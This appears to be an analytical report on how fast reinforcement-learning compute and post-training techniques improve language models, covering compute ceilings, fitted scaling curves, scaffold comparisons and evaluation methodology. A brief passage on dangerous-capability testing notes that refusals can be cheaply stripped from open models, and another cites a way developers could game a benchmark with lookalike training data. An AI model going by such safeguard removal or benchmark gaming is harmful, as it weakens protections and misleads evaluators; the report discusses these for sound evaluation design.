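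A yearly rate of improvement that combines the effects of more reinforcement-learning compute and better techniques can't simply be extended into the future. Reinforcement learning started as a very small part of the training budget, so developers could multiply it by ten without spending much more overall. Once it makes up a large part of the budget, it can only grow about as fast as the budget does. Better techniques aren't limited in this way, but they arrive at an uneven pace.

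### Growth so far

The figure for o3 comes from a chart OpenAI showed at the model's launch. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the chart almost certainly counts only reinforcement-learning compute, because the earliest version of o1 on it scored about 25% on AIME with 10,000 times less compute than o3. That score would be very unlikely if the chart counted all of the model's training. o3 came out four months after o1, and tenfold growth every four months would be 1,000-fold a year. But this is only one increase at one company, and the time between releases may differ from the time between training runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

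For some open models, one can compare post-training with pre-training directly:

| Model | What the figure counts | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | All post-training | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | Reinforcement learning | 3.75% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Reinforcement learning | <0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | Reinforcement learning | <1% |
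| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Reinforcement learning | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | All post-training | >10% |

DeepSeek's models show the clearest growth. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pre-training cost, at least fifty times V3's share of 0.2% a year earlier. That comparison somewhat overstates the change, because V3 learned from the outputs of an R1 model and the 0.2% excludes the compute used to train R1. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 matches GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks but has less world knowledge than the leading closed models, and attributes the gap to fewer total training FLOP. So the large post-training budget didn't make up for less pre-training on world knowledge.

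Sources disagree about how much compute R1's reinforcement learning used. Khatri and colleagues put the figure for R1-Zero, a sibling model, at 100,000 GPU-hours, which gives the 3.75% in the table. Epoch AI uses an outside estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1, or about 20% of V3's pre-training. Even allowing for the difference between the two models, 20% looks too high. If DeepSeek's chips ran at the speed Epoch assumes for Nvidia's closely related H100, 100,000 GPU-hours would come to about 10^23 FLOP, or 3 to 4% of V3's pre-training.

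The low shares for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra show that a good reasoning model doesn't always need much reinforcement learning. Llama-Nemotron scored about as well as R1 and o1. Both developers had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other companies' models, so those companies had already done much of the reinforcement learning.

A developer can also raise the share by doing less pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI did this with GPT-5, focusing on post-training a smaller model. This saves compute because the model has to generate every attempt it learns from, and a smaller model needs less compute to generate text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models had grown roughly 100-fold per generation, and continuing that trend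 would have taken 10^27 FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5. Josh You of Epoch believes OpenAI found the large GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, though this is an outsider's guess.

### The ceiling on growth

Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget and grows tenfold every six months, while everything else stays constant:

| Month | Reinforcement learning | Everything else | Total | Increase in total over six months |
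|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | – |
| 6 | 10 | 99 | 109 | 1.1x |
| 12 | 100 | 99 | 199 | 1.8x |
| 18 | 1,000 | 99 | 1,099 | 5.5x |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds 9% to total training compute. By month 12, reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training, and the next tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. If pre-training compute also grows fourfold a year, reinforcement learning catches up after about 17 months instead of 12. Cutting pre-training to make room for reinforcement learning doesn't help for long, since going from half the budget to all of it only doubles reinforcement-learning compute.

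After that, reinforcement-learning compute can grow only as fast as total compute, which Epoch AI estimates is growing about 4x a year. In the example, reinforcement-learning compute had been growing 100x a year. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points to a benchmark score, compute growth adds 20 points a year before the ceiling and 6 points a year after it. If better techniques add a steady 5 points a year, the total falls from 25 points a year to 11. A forecast that assumed gains would stay at 25 points a year would overstate them by more than a factor of 2.

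It isn't clear when the leading developers reach the point of using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were moving from spending about $1 million on reinforcement learning towards spending hundreds of millions or billions. Epoch estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy about 10^26 FLOP, close to the largest training runs at the time, and thought growth could slow within about a year. Toby Ord thinks a chart from Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggests that xAI had already reached parity. In October 2025, he guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached it but were probably close.

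Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no clear slowdown by June 2026. The leading developers may not have reached the ceiling by then, or better techniques and more pre-training may have made up for it. Meta, at least, was still increasing this kind of training. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for its latest model, without giving a number.

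Growth could also stall for reasons other than cost. Epoch AI notes that developers may run out of problems that are difficult, varied and easy to check. They may also need many experiments to find which problems and reward methods work. Those experiments could use a lot of compute, since development took up most of the Olmo team's post-training GPU-hours.

### What a larger training run buys

Khatri and colleagues measured how much a model improves as reinforcement learning continues. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

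R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the model's success rate on held-out problems after the run has used compute C, and R₀ is its success rate at the start. A is the success rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the success rate is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, a model starts at 30% with a ceiling (A) of 60%, a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 45% after 2,000 hours, 57% after 20,000 and 59.7% after 200,000. If a better method raises B to 2, the model reaches 59.7% after 20,000 hours instead of 200,000. If the method raises A instead, the model can score above 60%, which it could never do with the old method.

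The study used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on maths problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each. Khatri and colleagues first compared methods in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The actual scores followed the prediction closely.

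| Change to the recipe | Effect on the ceiling (A) | Effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A different formula for updating the model (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher | CISPO is more efficient |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 | No clear gain |
| Dropping problems the model already solves at least 90% of the time | Higher | – |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
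| More problems per training step | Higher | Slower at first |
| Generating new attempts continuously, with less idle time | About the same | Much higher |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | About the same | Little change |

Whether a choice affects the ceiling or efficiency depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues reversed ScaleRL's choices one at a time, the changes mostly affected efficiency and barely moved the ceiling. Even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in that test, though it still helped a larger one. Repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the 0.09 effect in the original test was probably real but specific to the older recipe.

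A fitted ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of training problems. Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. So when a run levels off, more of the same training won't help much, but a bigger base model or new problems still could.

Comparing recipes at a small scale can be misleading. Larger batches and longer answers looked worse at first but did better later, so a developer that judged them by short runs would have rejected both. This also makes it hard to estimate how fast techniques alone improve models, because a technique's value depends on how much compute the developer uses with it.

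### Do the returns level off?

A simpler alternative to the S-curve is a log-linear law, which is a straight line on a log scale and has no ceiling. The middle of an S-curve also looks almost straight on that scale, so a short run isn't enough to tell which is right.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both the straight line and the S-curve on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, a run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on maths and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were fairly reliable for maths and much less so for programming and planning.

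Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) claims log-linear gains on the training data and smooth improvement on tasks the model hadn't seen. It measures compute in training steps and gives no FLOP figures. Steps may understate the compute if the model's answers get longer during training, so the claim is hard to compare with the other results.

More compute doesn't always bring regular returns; that depends on the task and how it's scored. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The usual score, average reward per game, didn't rise smoothly enough to predict. The researchers then gave the networks Elo ratings, as in chess, by comparing their rewards in the same game. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, which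 means the network with more compute wins nearly 80% of the time. The trend allowed predictions up to 100 times beyond the original experiments. But in Craftax, the best model size temporarily shrank as compute increased, and the researchers argue that not every environment has scaling laws. Because the tasks were games, the results are only indirect evidence about language models.

### How the returns depend on pre-training

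In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied pre-training and reinforcement learning together, which would be far too expensive with frontier models. They pre-trained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. Most of their runs were too short to show where scores would level off, so they fitted straight lines. Models with better pre-training scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more pre-training data also gained more from each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

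For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A law fitted across larger models gives a best share of about 20% for 50 million parameters and 28% for 680 million. If about 25% were also best for frontier models, growth in reinforcement-learning compute would slow before the two stages used equal amounts. In the example above, reinforcement learning would reach 25% only about three months before parity, so the exact share hardly changes when the slowdown comes.

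The law for these chess models covers budgets of up to 10^21 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the largest current training runs. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths. More pre-training again led to higher scores and faster gains, but that test didn't measure the best split.

The share also depends on whether the developer wants the model to succeed on its first attempt or at least once in many. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. It raised the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts much less, and additional pre-training often raised that chance more. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with up to 1,024 attempts: after reinforcement learning, models usually did better on the first attempt but often solved fewer problems across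 all attempts than before, especially in maths. However, on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model had rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

So reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, and sometimes extends what it can do. The difference matters for misuse because someone who can make many attempts and recognise a success gains less from better first attempts than an ordinary user does. Meta reports that Muse Spark improved both with one attempt and with 16, although only for the problems it trained on.

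### Reinforcement learning compared with longer thinking

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient use of compute, mainly from two charts of o1's AIME scores that OpenAI published with the model. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats this as half the slope. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

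Small differences in reading the charts change the estimate considerably. If scores rise 33 points over two orders of magnitude of compute, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase, gaining 60 points takes about 4,300 times more compute rather than 10,000. The chart from o3's launch gives a similar slope, roughly 62 points over four orders of magnitude. Ord also finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to get the same score, which fits his rule that ten times the training is worth about three times the thinking. He sees the same threefold difference between o3 and GPT-5, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and he has no direct figure for that.

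Ord then compares both with pre-training. Earlier research suggests that 100 times more pre-training, about one GPT generation, improves a model roughly as much as 1,000 times more inference. By his rule, the same improvement would take a million times more reinforcement learning. He thinks developers had already increased reinforcement learning by about that much by October 2025 while at most doubling their total training cost. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

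In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agrees that when a model can solve a task at all, longer thinking is often a more efficient way to improve than more reinforcement learning. But more training can let a model do tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of thinking, and an exchange rate between thinking and training doesn't capture this.

Epoch also considers the data too thin to support the 10,000x figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes come from few points. Better methods could also change the slope a lot. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as an older method. If OpenAI doubled its slope, the same gain would take two orders of magnitude more compute instead of four, or 100x instead of 10,000x. The ScaleRL runs used much less compute than o1 or o3, so they don't show that OpenAI achieved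 this. It plausibly did improve its methods, though, because it had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while that was still a small part of the cost.

Ord also worries about the cost of using these models, since users pay for the longer thinking every time. Epoch replies that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, through smaller models, shorter reasoning and better hardware. At a factor of 10, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. Epoch cautions that the decline may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate it because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones score better than their actual ability warrants.

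Falling costs make an existing capability cheaper, but they don't show how much a further tenfold increase in training would add, so they don't refute Ord's claim about returns. They could still help at the frontier, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating attempts. If generating text gets cheaper, the same budget pays for more training, even after reinforcement learning has reached its maximum share.

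## How can gains on an unchanged model be tracked over time?

The most direct way to measure how fast post-training improves an existing model is to keep the model fixed and change the techniques. A tester would choose several base models with public parameters, so that nobody can alter or withdraw them later. Each year, the tester would apply that year's best fine-tuning data, reinforcement-learning recipes, tools and scaffolds to each model, then run the same tests with the same limits on inference compute. Lifland and colleagues called for experiments of this kind in 2024, noting that code for many techniques is free online, though they expected practical difficulties. Nobody seems to have run such a study over several years, but smaller experiments cover parts of it.

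The table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like for two base models. Both were trained with the same recipe, but Model B used ten times as much training compute as Model A.

| Techniques | Model A, 1 million tokens per task | Model A, 10 million tokens per task | Model B, 1 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 24% | 35% |
| 2025 | 28% | 35% | 45% |
| 2026 | 34% | 43% | 56% |

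With 1 million tokens per task, Model A gains 8 points in the first year and 6 in the second, an average of 7 points a year. We can convert this into compute using the top row, where ten times the training compute adds 15 points with 2024 techniques and 1 million tokens. On a log-linear scale, the two-year gain of 14 points is equivalent to 10^(14/15), or about 8.6, times the compute, which is 2.9x a year.

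Model B gains 21 points over the same two years. That is more than the gap between the two models' scores in 2024, so a proper conversion would need a third, larger model. Extending the line anyway gives about 5x a year. If real gains also grow with model size, a rate measured on small open models would be too low for frontier models, which is one reason to test several sizes.

### Keeping the comparison fair

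Unequal token limits would distort the result. If the tester ran the 2024 techniques with 1 million tokens and the 2026 techniques with 10 million, Model A would appear to gain 23 points instead of 14, and the yearly factor would double to 5.8x.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found effects of this size in practice. Its *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a hacking exercise can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The trend across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

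It's better to test at several token limits and report the whole curve, because no single limit is correct. AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A technique that keeps an old model working productively for hours could look useless under such a limit. But a high limit can make the tests too easy. In May 2026, AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its time-horizon estimates, because without it models succeeded too often for the horizons to be calculated. Testing at several limits also shows what people with different budgets could do with the model, from someone with little money to a well-funded group.

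*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template. It tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with the same scaffold, five attempts per task and limits of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a model's context filled up, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary so that the model could continue. The study held the techniques around the model fixed while the models changed. To measure post-training progress, researchers would run the same protocol on one old base model, post-trained with successively newer methods.

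The rules of the test also determine which techniques can help. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, which raised scores on every benchmark. Telling the model whether each answer was correct helped most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. If a tester began allowing repeated submissions or this feedback halfway through a study, scores would jump without any new technique.

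Elicitation effort has to stay equal too. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of concentrated work on one model's prompts, tools and scaffold raised its success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a larger difference: Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. So if a tester spent a day on last year's techniques and two weeks on this year's, the measured gain could come mostly from the extra work. The old techniques need as much tuning as the new ones, on practice tasks that don't count towards the final score.

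To see how techniques combine, the tester has to run them separately and together. Ten techniques have 1,024 possible combinations. A smaller plan would test 22 versions: the plain model, each technique alone, all ten together, and each set of nine. Comparing each set of nine with all ten shows how much the missing technique adds when the others are present, which Lifland and colleagues had to guess.

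Even this plan would be fairly expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's suite of short hacking exercises would cost about $3,550 per model version. Testing 22 versions of each of three base models would cost about $230,000, before any spending on fine-tuning or staff. Small open models should be cheaper to run than the models AISI tested.

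Repeated runs are necessary because scores vary by chance. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated runs of an unchanged 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. Over the first 25 runs, its score on AIME 2024 ranged from 60% to 80%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If a useless technique were tested with one run before it was added and one after, the score could easily rise by as much as the yearly gains in the invented table. Averaging 25 runs reduces the standard error to about 1.2 points. More runs don't make up for having few questions, however, and AIME 2024 has only 30. The FrontierMath set that McFadyen and colleagues used had 12, so each question was worth more than 8 points.

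The tests also need new questions every year. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks behind METR's time horizons have published descriptions, so a developer could commission training data that closely resembles them. Because the base model is fixed, questions written after its pre-training can't have leaked into it, though they can still leak into later fine-tuning data. New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the tester should also run some of the old techniques on them.

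Finally, the tasks should resemble the dangerous capability in question. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight in METR's 2024 task set, while cybersecurity made up 2%. AISI has more relevant tests, including The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On tasks like these, a model may fail because it refuses to help. AISI notes that simple methods can cheaply remove refusals from open models, so a tester interested in misuse should remove them before testing. Otherwise, part of the measured gain might come from the model refusing less often.

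### Old and new scaffolds on the same model

METR's 2024 experiment met several of these conditions. METR ran much the same series of scaffolds on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, chose tasks that had not been used to develop the scaffolds, and allowed 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off. It also left out GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model.

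Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the 26-point gain from OpenAI's post-training is clear, but the further 8-point gain from METR's own scaffolds is not. METR also put most of its effort into GPT-4, so the GPT-3.5 results don't show how much a weaker model can gain with equal effort. AutoGPT, a well-known open-source agent, did noticeably worse than METR's most basic scaffold, so more elaborate scaffolds don't necessarily perform better.

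A more recent test, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), compares scaffolds of very different ages. ReAct dates from 2022, while Claude Code and Codex are much newer programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have each optimised for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same time horizon with Claude Code as with METR's version of ReAct. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of random resamples of the data, close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds were equally good. GPT-5 did slightly worse with Codex than with Triframe, a more complex METR scaffold, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

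METR took some care to make the comparison fair. Each model had the same token budget with both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR read the tasks on which the newer scaffolds did unusually badly, and corrected cases where the scoring code rejected right answers because of extra spaces or newlines. In a further run, it gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result.

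Still, the test may undervalue the newer scaffolds. Claude Code and Codex are mainly for working with a person, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 sometimes ended its work by offering to do more if the user wanted. METR also thinks extra prompting against giving up early might have helped moderately. Even so, earlier checks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max found no major improvement from these scaffolds.

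Scaffolds seem to have mattered more in 2024. On SWE-bench, the programming benchmark, AISI tracked over time the best model with a minimal scaffold and the best combination of a model and an outside developer's scaffold. The gap was widest in late 2024, when better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. For a time, even the newest models with a minimal scaffold did worse than the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since narrowed.

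One explanation is that developers now train models to do what scaffolds used to do, such as planning, checking and retrying. If so, some of the progress has moved from the scaffold into the model's parameters, and a newer scaffold would add little to a recent model but could still help an old one. AISI suggests other explanations: the benchmark may have become too easy, or scaffold developers may not have caught up with the newest models. Testing old and new scaffolds on both a 2024 model and a 2026 model would help decide between these explanations.

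On other tasks, the choice of scaffold still makes a large difference. Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files, using five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and three attempts per question. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 14 for Claude Opus 4.7. The Opus gap rose to 28 points when the many runs affected by a software fault were excluded. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results didn't support this.

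The 28 points are not a reliable measure of progress in scaffold design. The ReAct baseline had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so the tools may explain some of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, and would then add less when reasoning is on.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists 18 models under several scaffolds. In a 2026 analysis of it, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a scaffold built for a particular benchmark sometimes matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, the same change of scaffold improved some models' results and worsened others'. The specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, and the researchers warn that the data can't show how scaffolds have improved over time.

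These comparisons show how much the choice of scaffold can matter at one moment. Turning them into a rate would require the best scaffold available at each date, and which scaffold is best would depend on the model. In preliminary tests, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. A tester who used only one scaffold each year could therefore mistake a poor match between scaffold and model for a lack of progress.

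### Successive releases on one base

A developer that keeps improving the post-training of the same base model unintentionally runs part of this experiment. DeepSeek did this with the base model of V3, released in December 2024. The table collects the scores of the models DeepSeek built on that base.

| Model | Release | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per AIME question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
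| V3 | December 2024 | 39.2 | – | 40.5 | – |
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | 77.9 | – | – | – |
| R1 | January 2025 | – | 70.0 | 63.5 | 12,000 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 91.4 | 87.5 | 73.3 | 23,000 |

The V3 scores come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, R1-Zero's from *DeepSeek-R1*, and the AIME 2025 scores from DeepSeek's description of R1-0528. ActuIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* gives R1-0528's AIME 2024 score, and VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* gives the two later results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time, so V3's score may be based on a different set of problems from the other two.

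On AIME 2024, the score rose by 52 points in about five months. Nearly 39 of those points came in the first month, with the switch to reasoning training, and the remaining 13.5 took four months. A yearly rate calculated from these scores would mostly reflect whether the series starts just before or just after that switch. (The later gain is also harder to judge, because a model that already scores 78% can gain at most 22 more points.)

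R1-0528 also used more inference compute than R1, generating almost twice as many tokens per AIME question. In Toby Ord's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about 30 points on a practice version of AIME for each tenfold increase in output length. At that rate, the extra length would account for roughly 9 of the 17.5 points between R1 and R1-0528 on AIME 2025. Ord's figures are for a different model and a slightly different test, so the true number could easily be much lower or higher. Running both DeepSeek models with the same token limits would give a better estimate, and anyone with enough computing power could do it because the models' parameters are public.

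Longer answers also complicate an experiment that DeepSeek ran on its older V2.5 model. Training it on R1's outputs raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 74.6 to 83.2, but nearly doubled the average length of its answers, from 769 to 1,510. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same training raised the score from 31.1 to 37.4 with answers only 9% longer. The LiveCodeBench result is therefore better evidence that a new technique improved an old model without much extra inference compute.

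According to VentureBeat, DeepSeek credits R1-0528's gains to more compute and better algorithms in post-training. Without figures for that compute, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better methods. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Releases New R1-0528 Model on Hugging Face* reports that an updated V3, released in March 2025, incorporated some of R1's reinforcement learning, so even DeepSeek's plain model had more reasoning training in March than in December.

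The comparison stops being like for like with V3.1, in August 2025, because DeepSeek trained the base on more text before post-training it. V3.2 builds on V3.1 and had further pre-training of its own. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's gains to more reinforcement-learning compute. That may be right, but the scores alone can't separate this effect from the changes to the base. A clean test would apply V3.2's post-training to the original V3 base.

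Comparisons can also go wrong when two things change at once, as in V3.2's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The model scored 46.4 with reasoning on in Claude Code, and 39.3 with reasoning off in a different scaffold, Terminus. DeepSeek had to change scaffolds because its way of managing the model's context didn't work with Terminus. The 7-point difference therefore can't be attributed to either the reasoning mode or the scaffold alone.

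Interconnects describes an update to OLMoE Instruct that raised its average score from 35 to 48. This isn't a clean test either, because mid-training may have contributed to the gain. It was also a single update by the original developer. This example and DeepSeek's both show that large gains are possible within months, but neither shows how long such gains would continue.

A benchmark for AI agents comes closer to the full design in some ways. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* describes a test in which an agent post-trains four small base models with a fixed amount of compute. The agent chooses the data and the training method without human help, and its score is an average over seven benchmarks. Because the base models and the compute stay the same, rising scores would show how much more capability newer agents can get out of old models. But the scores would combine two effects, because a newer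 agent may know better techniques or may be better at carrying out old ones. The rate of improvement measured on small models may also not apply to large ones.

### What outsiders can't see

Closed models are much harder to study. Outsiders can try new scaffolds on a closed model while its developer keeps that version available, but they can apply a new reinforcement-learning recipe only as far as the developer's fine-tuning service allows. They also usually have to guess which releases share a base model, as METR did with GPT-4 Turbo and Epoch's researchers did with o1.

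Developers occasionally hint at whether the base model has changed. When Dario Amodei attributed most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 to post-training, he added that Anthropic was not far from releasing a bigger base model. This suggests that the earlier versions used a base of about the same size. His remark doesn't rule out further pre-training, and he gave no figure for post-training compute.

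Some evaluators learn more, but they can't always publish it. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement, with no changes to its architecture or training incentives that were critical to the risks it was assessing. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. That range is so wide that even an evaluator who knew exactly what had changed in training could have trouble measuring the effect of one update.

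## Which of the three is faster once they are put in the same units?

From about 2018 to 2024, training compute probably grew faster than post-training improved models. Since the first reasoning models came out in late 2024, post-training may have been the faster of the two, at least in maths and programming. Both conclusions are uncertain because only the compute figure is based on much data.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Anthropic's informal estimate for post-training is 3x a year, from a footnote quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the company's safety policy. The table converts these and the earlier estimates to orders of magnitude.

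| Source of progress | Period | Method | Factor a year | Orders of magnitude a year | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2020–2026 | Trend in outside estimates of FLOP | 5 | 0.70 | Fairly good, weaker for recent closed models |
| Pre-training efficiency | 2012–2023 | Equation fitted to 231 models | 3 | 0.48 | Weak to moderate |
| Efficiency, including much of developers' own post-training | 2023–2025 | Scores of finished models, with the return to compute taken from 12 models | 6 | 0.78 | Weak |
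| Post-training, Anthropic's figure | 2018–2024 | Informal estimate | 3 | 0.48 | Very weak |
| Post-training, Lifland and colleagues | 2020–2023 | 19 dated techniques, with guesses about overlap | 4 to 40 | 0.6 to 1.6 | Very weak |

The gain from reasoning training was about 10x on a few maths and science benchmarks. It doesn't belong in the table because it was a one-time gain with no annual rate.

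Compute scaling is faster than Anthropic's figure for post-training, but within the range given by Lifland and colleagues, who described their inputs as guesswork. The efficiency rows are also less certain than they look. After an update to the data, Epoch AI gives the 3x estimate a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x, or 0.18 to 1.81 orders of magnitude, which covers every other number in the table.

### Why the rows can't be added

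Anthropic's footnote multiplies 4.2x for compute, 2.8x for algorithmic efficiency and 3x for post-training to get 35x a year. This is reasonable if, as seems likely, the 2.8x comes from the 2024 study that left post-training out. Replacing the 2.8x with the newer 6x would give 76x a year, but it would count much of the gain from post-training twice, because the 6x comes from the scores of finished models.

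Post-training also uses compute, so multiplying growth in total training compute by the gain from post-training counts some compute twice. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning one year, then 400 and 100 the next. Total training compute grows about 5x, and pre-training compute grows 4x. If the reinforcement learning improves the model as much as tripling its pre-training compute would, the combined gain is 4 × 3, or 12x. Multiplying 5x by 3 gives 15x because it counts the 100 units of reinforcement learning both as compute and through the improvement they bring. Most compute estimates cover only pre-training, which avoids this error but makes growth in reinforcement-learning compute look like progress in post-training methods.

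None of the rows include inference compute, so a technique that makes answers 20 times longer appears to need almost no extra compute. But for someone on a small budget, a gain from longer answers isn't equivalent to a better-trained model.

The rates may not even be independent. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that better methods come from experiments and that compute, not the number of researchers, limits how many experiments a developer can run. If A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the compute spent on experiments, their model is

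dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

They estimate that efficiency, A, grows about 3.5x a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. If experimental compute grows as fast as training compute, at 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, then λ/β, the ratio of efficiency growth to experimental compute growth, is about 0.78. Halving experimental compute growth to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year (about 2.2x) would then cut efficiency growth to 0.27 (less than 1.9x). So the efficiency rows wouldn't show how fast models would keep improving if compute stopped growing.

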